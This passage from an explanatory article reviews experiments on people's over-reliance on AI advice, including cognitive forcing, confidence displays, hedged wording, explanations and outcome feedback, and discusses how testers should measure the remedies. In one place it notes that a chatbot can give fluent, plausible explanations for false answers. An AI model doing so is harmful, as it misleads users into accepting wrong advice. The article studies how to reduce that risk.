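
Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of forcing. A 30-second delay can add 50 minutes to a hundred decisions, while clicking a button takes almost no time, so a company could reasonably try the button first.

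A second opinion makes people stop and think when the two advisers disagree. It can backfire when they agree on a mistake, as it did in the trivia tournaments. Two AIs with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes, so a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer would probably be a better second adviser than another AI.

### Showing people when to doubt the AI

Making people stop on every case wastes effort where the AI is the better judge. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried to work out whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right on each case. Their participants used details such as education and occupation to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

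Participants first judged 20 cases alone. The system inferred simple rules that would produce their answers, and participants corrected any rules that didn't match how they thought. For each new case, the system found similar people with known incomes, applied the participant's rules to them and calculated how often the rules gave the right answer. It then compared that figure with the AI's confidence.

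The system used this comparison in three ways. The table shows the results for 289 participants, who judged another 20 cases. The AI alone was right on 70% of those cases.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | p-value against AI's confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% | – |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% | – |
| AI's answer and both parties' chances of being right | 75.8% | 0.078 |
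| AI's answer, but only after answering first if the person was likelier to be right | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| AI's answer only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% | 0.078 |

With these three versions, people accepted less of the AI's wrong advice than with confidence alone, although the difference was only marginally significant for the version that displayed both chances. None of the versions significantly reduced agreement with right advice, but people without an AI already answered correctly on 80% of the cases the AI got right, so good advice could not help much. When the person seemed likelier to be right than the AI but the AI was also right, people did worse if its answer was hidden than if they could see it.

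Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, and this experiment suggests it works better when the system uses it only for cases the person is good at. The method needs past cases with known answers, and each new user has to spend time teaching the system how they decide. It could suit inspectors who judge thousands of castings, but probably not someone who asks a chatbot one question about their taxes.

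#### Confidence and known weaknesses

Displaying the AI's confidence didn't help in that experiment, but it did in a similar one. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (*Beyond Predictions*, 2025) asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 cases, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

One group saw the AI's confidence. Another saw the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people, such as 82.5%. To estimate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second model to find where the AI tended to go wrong. This model was a rough guide, because its predictions of whether the AI would be right were correct only 66% of the time.

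| Help from the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. The researchers didn't report a direct comparison between these two groups and people who saw only the AI's answer. Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people follow it more but had little effect on their results.

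The experiment also shows how a confidence display can do harm. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the confidence figure was suitably low for four of the AI's eight mistakes and misleadingly high for the other four. The next table shows how much each display multiplied the odds that people followed the AI, compared with showing only its answer.

| AI's answer | With confidence | With accuracy on similar cases |
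|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, with a high figure | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Both displays helped people reject the AI's low-confidence mistakes but made them more likely to accept its high-confidence ones. Across all eight mistakes, the two effects roughly cancelled out. The higher scores therefore came mainly from people accepting more good advice, so the displays did more to fix under-reliance than over-reliance. A confidence display could increase over-reliance if the AI makes most of its mistakes with high confidence, so a developer should check how many are like this before adding one.

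Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases calibrated their trust slightly better than showing them its confidence. But the differences in how often people followed wrong advice were not statistically significant, and the group that saw confidence had the higher average score.

Chatbots can express uncertainty in words instead of percentages, and the choice of words can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

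| Opening | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be chance. But these figures measure how much people relied on the chatbot, not whether they relied on the right answers. Expressions of doubt improve decisions only if the chatbot uses them more often when it is wrong, since hedging every answer amounts to repeating a general warning.

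### Explanations that are cheap to check

Explanations are a popular remedy, but on average they have added little to the AI's advice. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 11 comparisons between advice with and without an explanation. Explanations improved performance by an average of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The researchers estimated that the effect in a new study would likely fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so some explanations may help a lot and others may do real harm.

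Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that whether explanations reduce over-reliance depends on how much effort checking takes. When reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people will often skip it and accept the AI's answer, but they have a reason to use an explanation that makes a hard task quick to check.

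The researchers tested this with mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, while people in pilot tests working alone did so 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could spot the mistake.

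In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in the small or medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes too. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow. A highlighted route, for instance, is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right". Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

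These results support making checks easier, but a maze is an unusually favourable test because few AI mistakes are as obvious as a line through a wall. A chatbot can give a fluent, plausible explanation for a false answer. In the used-car experiment, for example, written explanations made people rely more on the advice whether it was right or wrong.

A useful explanation should therefore point to something the person can verify, such as the sentence in a contract that supports a claim. This can save a lot of time. Consider the developer whose five-minute checks were worthwhile only above an error rate of 2.6%. If the agent highlighted the few lines that mattered and cut the check to one minute, that threshold would fall to about 0.5%.

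Explanations can have benefits besides accuracy. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) reports a salary-prediction experiment with 112 people, in which information about the AI's uncertainty was enough to improve performance, while explanations improved people's understanding of the AI.

### Telling people how things turned out

Outcome feedback, which tells people the right answer after each decision, can make their responses to an AI more extreme, even though it seems an obvious way to calibrate trust. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to estimate the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants gave an estimate, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final one. Some then learned what had happened.

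Feedback made people give the AI's advice more weight, by about 0.3 standard deviations in each of two experiments. It also improved accuracy in the first experiment, by about half as much, but had no significant effect on accuracy in the second. Explanations had no reliable effect on accuracy or on how much weight people gave the advice.

With feedback, the share of final estimates that overshot the AI's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%. For example, someone might start at 40%, see the AI's estimate of 60% and finish at 70%. The share that moved away from the AI's estimate also rose, from 3.2% to 6.6%.

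Ahn and colleagues call overshooting the AI's estimate overtrust and moving away from it undertrust, and they report that feedback increased both. Neither response shows how reliable people believed the AI was, and overshooting wasn't always a mistake. On average, advice reduced people's errors until they had moved about twice the distance to the AI's estimate. Their results got worse when they moved further than that or moved away from the estimate.

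If following the AI had made their estimate worse for just one couple, people also tended to follow it less for the next, and their errors grew. This is a poor way to learn about an AI that is usually right, because one bad result is weak evidence of its overall accuracy.

Payment and feedback together worked much better in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where people rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. This may be because people can learn to recognise the next trap from a puzzle's solution, but learn little about one couple from the outcome of another couple's date. Showing results for many similar cases at once, such as the AI's record on the last hundred cracked castings, might keep people from overreacting to one mistake, but Ahn and colleagues didn't test this.

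### Checking for a false improvement

A remedy can appear to fix over-reliance just by making people reject nearly all of the AI's advice. Testers therefore have to compare how much more wrong advice people reject with how much more correct advice they reject.

Suppose the casting supplier tries two remedies for the confident tone, a stern warning at the start of each batch and a flag on the kinds of casting the AI often misjudges. All the numbers are invented. As before, accepting a wrong answer that misses a crack costs $300, and a false alarm costs $100.

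| | No remedy | Warning | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted in disagreements | 90% | 30% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted in disagreements | 95% | 35% | 90% |
| Right decisions per 100 castings | 80.1 | 74.1 | 85.0 |
| Cost of mistakes in disagreements | $3,350 | $2,510 | $1,660 |
| Extra time per 100 castings | – | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

With the warning, the inspector rejects 14.3 of the AI's 22 useful right answers, and the pair gets six fewer castings right than with no remedy. A supplier that counted only wrong answers accepted would still choose the warning. The gap between the two acceptance rates stays at five percentage points with the warning, so the inspector is no better at telling good advice from bad. With the flag, the gap grows to 50 points.

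The warning does save $840, because accepting a wrong answer costs three times as much as rejecting a right one. A company worried mainly about cracks could sensibly use it if nothing better were available. The flag saves twice as much, and the ten extra minutes it takes cost only $5 at a wage of $30 an hour.

Real results can be just as easy to misread. In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing exchanged one kind of mistake for another. A tester who counted only the AI mistakes people accepted would call it a success, while one who looked only at overall accuracy would call it useless. The exchange would be worthwhile in a job where following bad advice is especially dangerous.

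The tester should randomly assign users to the two groups, show both groups the same AI answers, and report RAIR and RSR together, along with the overall score, the consequences of mistakes and the time taken. The tester should also let some users switch the remedy off and count how many do, since a delay that works in a laboratory won't help staff who disable it.

Even when people accept fewer of the AI's mistakes, their over-trust may not have fallen. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately avoided influencing trust but reduced over-reliance. In the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Behzad and colleagues, trust ratings didn't differ significantly between versions even though behaviour did. To find out whether people's beliefs have changed, the tester has to ask them how accurate they expect the AI to be.

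Finally, the tester should repeat the test, with planted mistakes, after several weeks of normal use. People can get used to a prompt that made them think on the first day, as Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done with permission requests.
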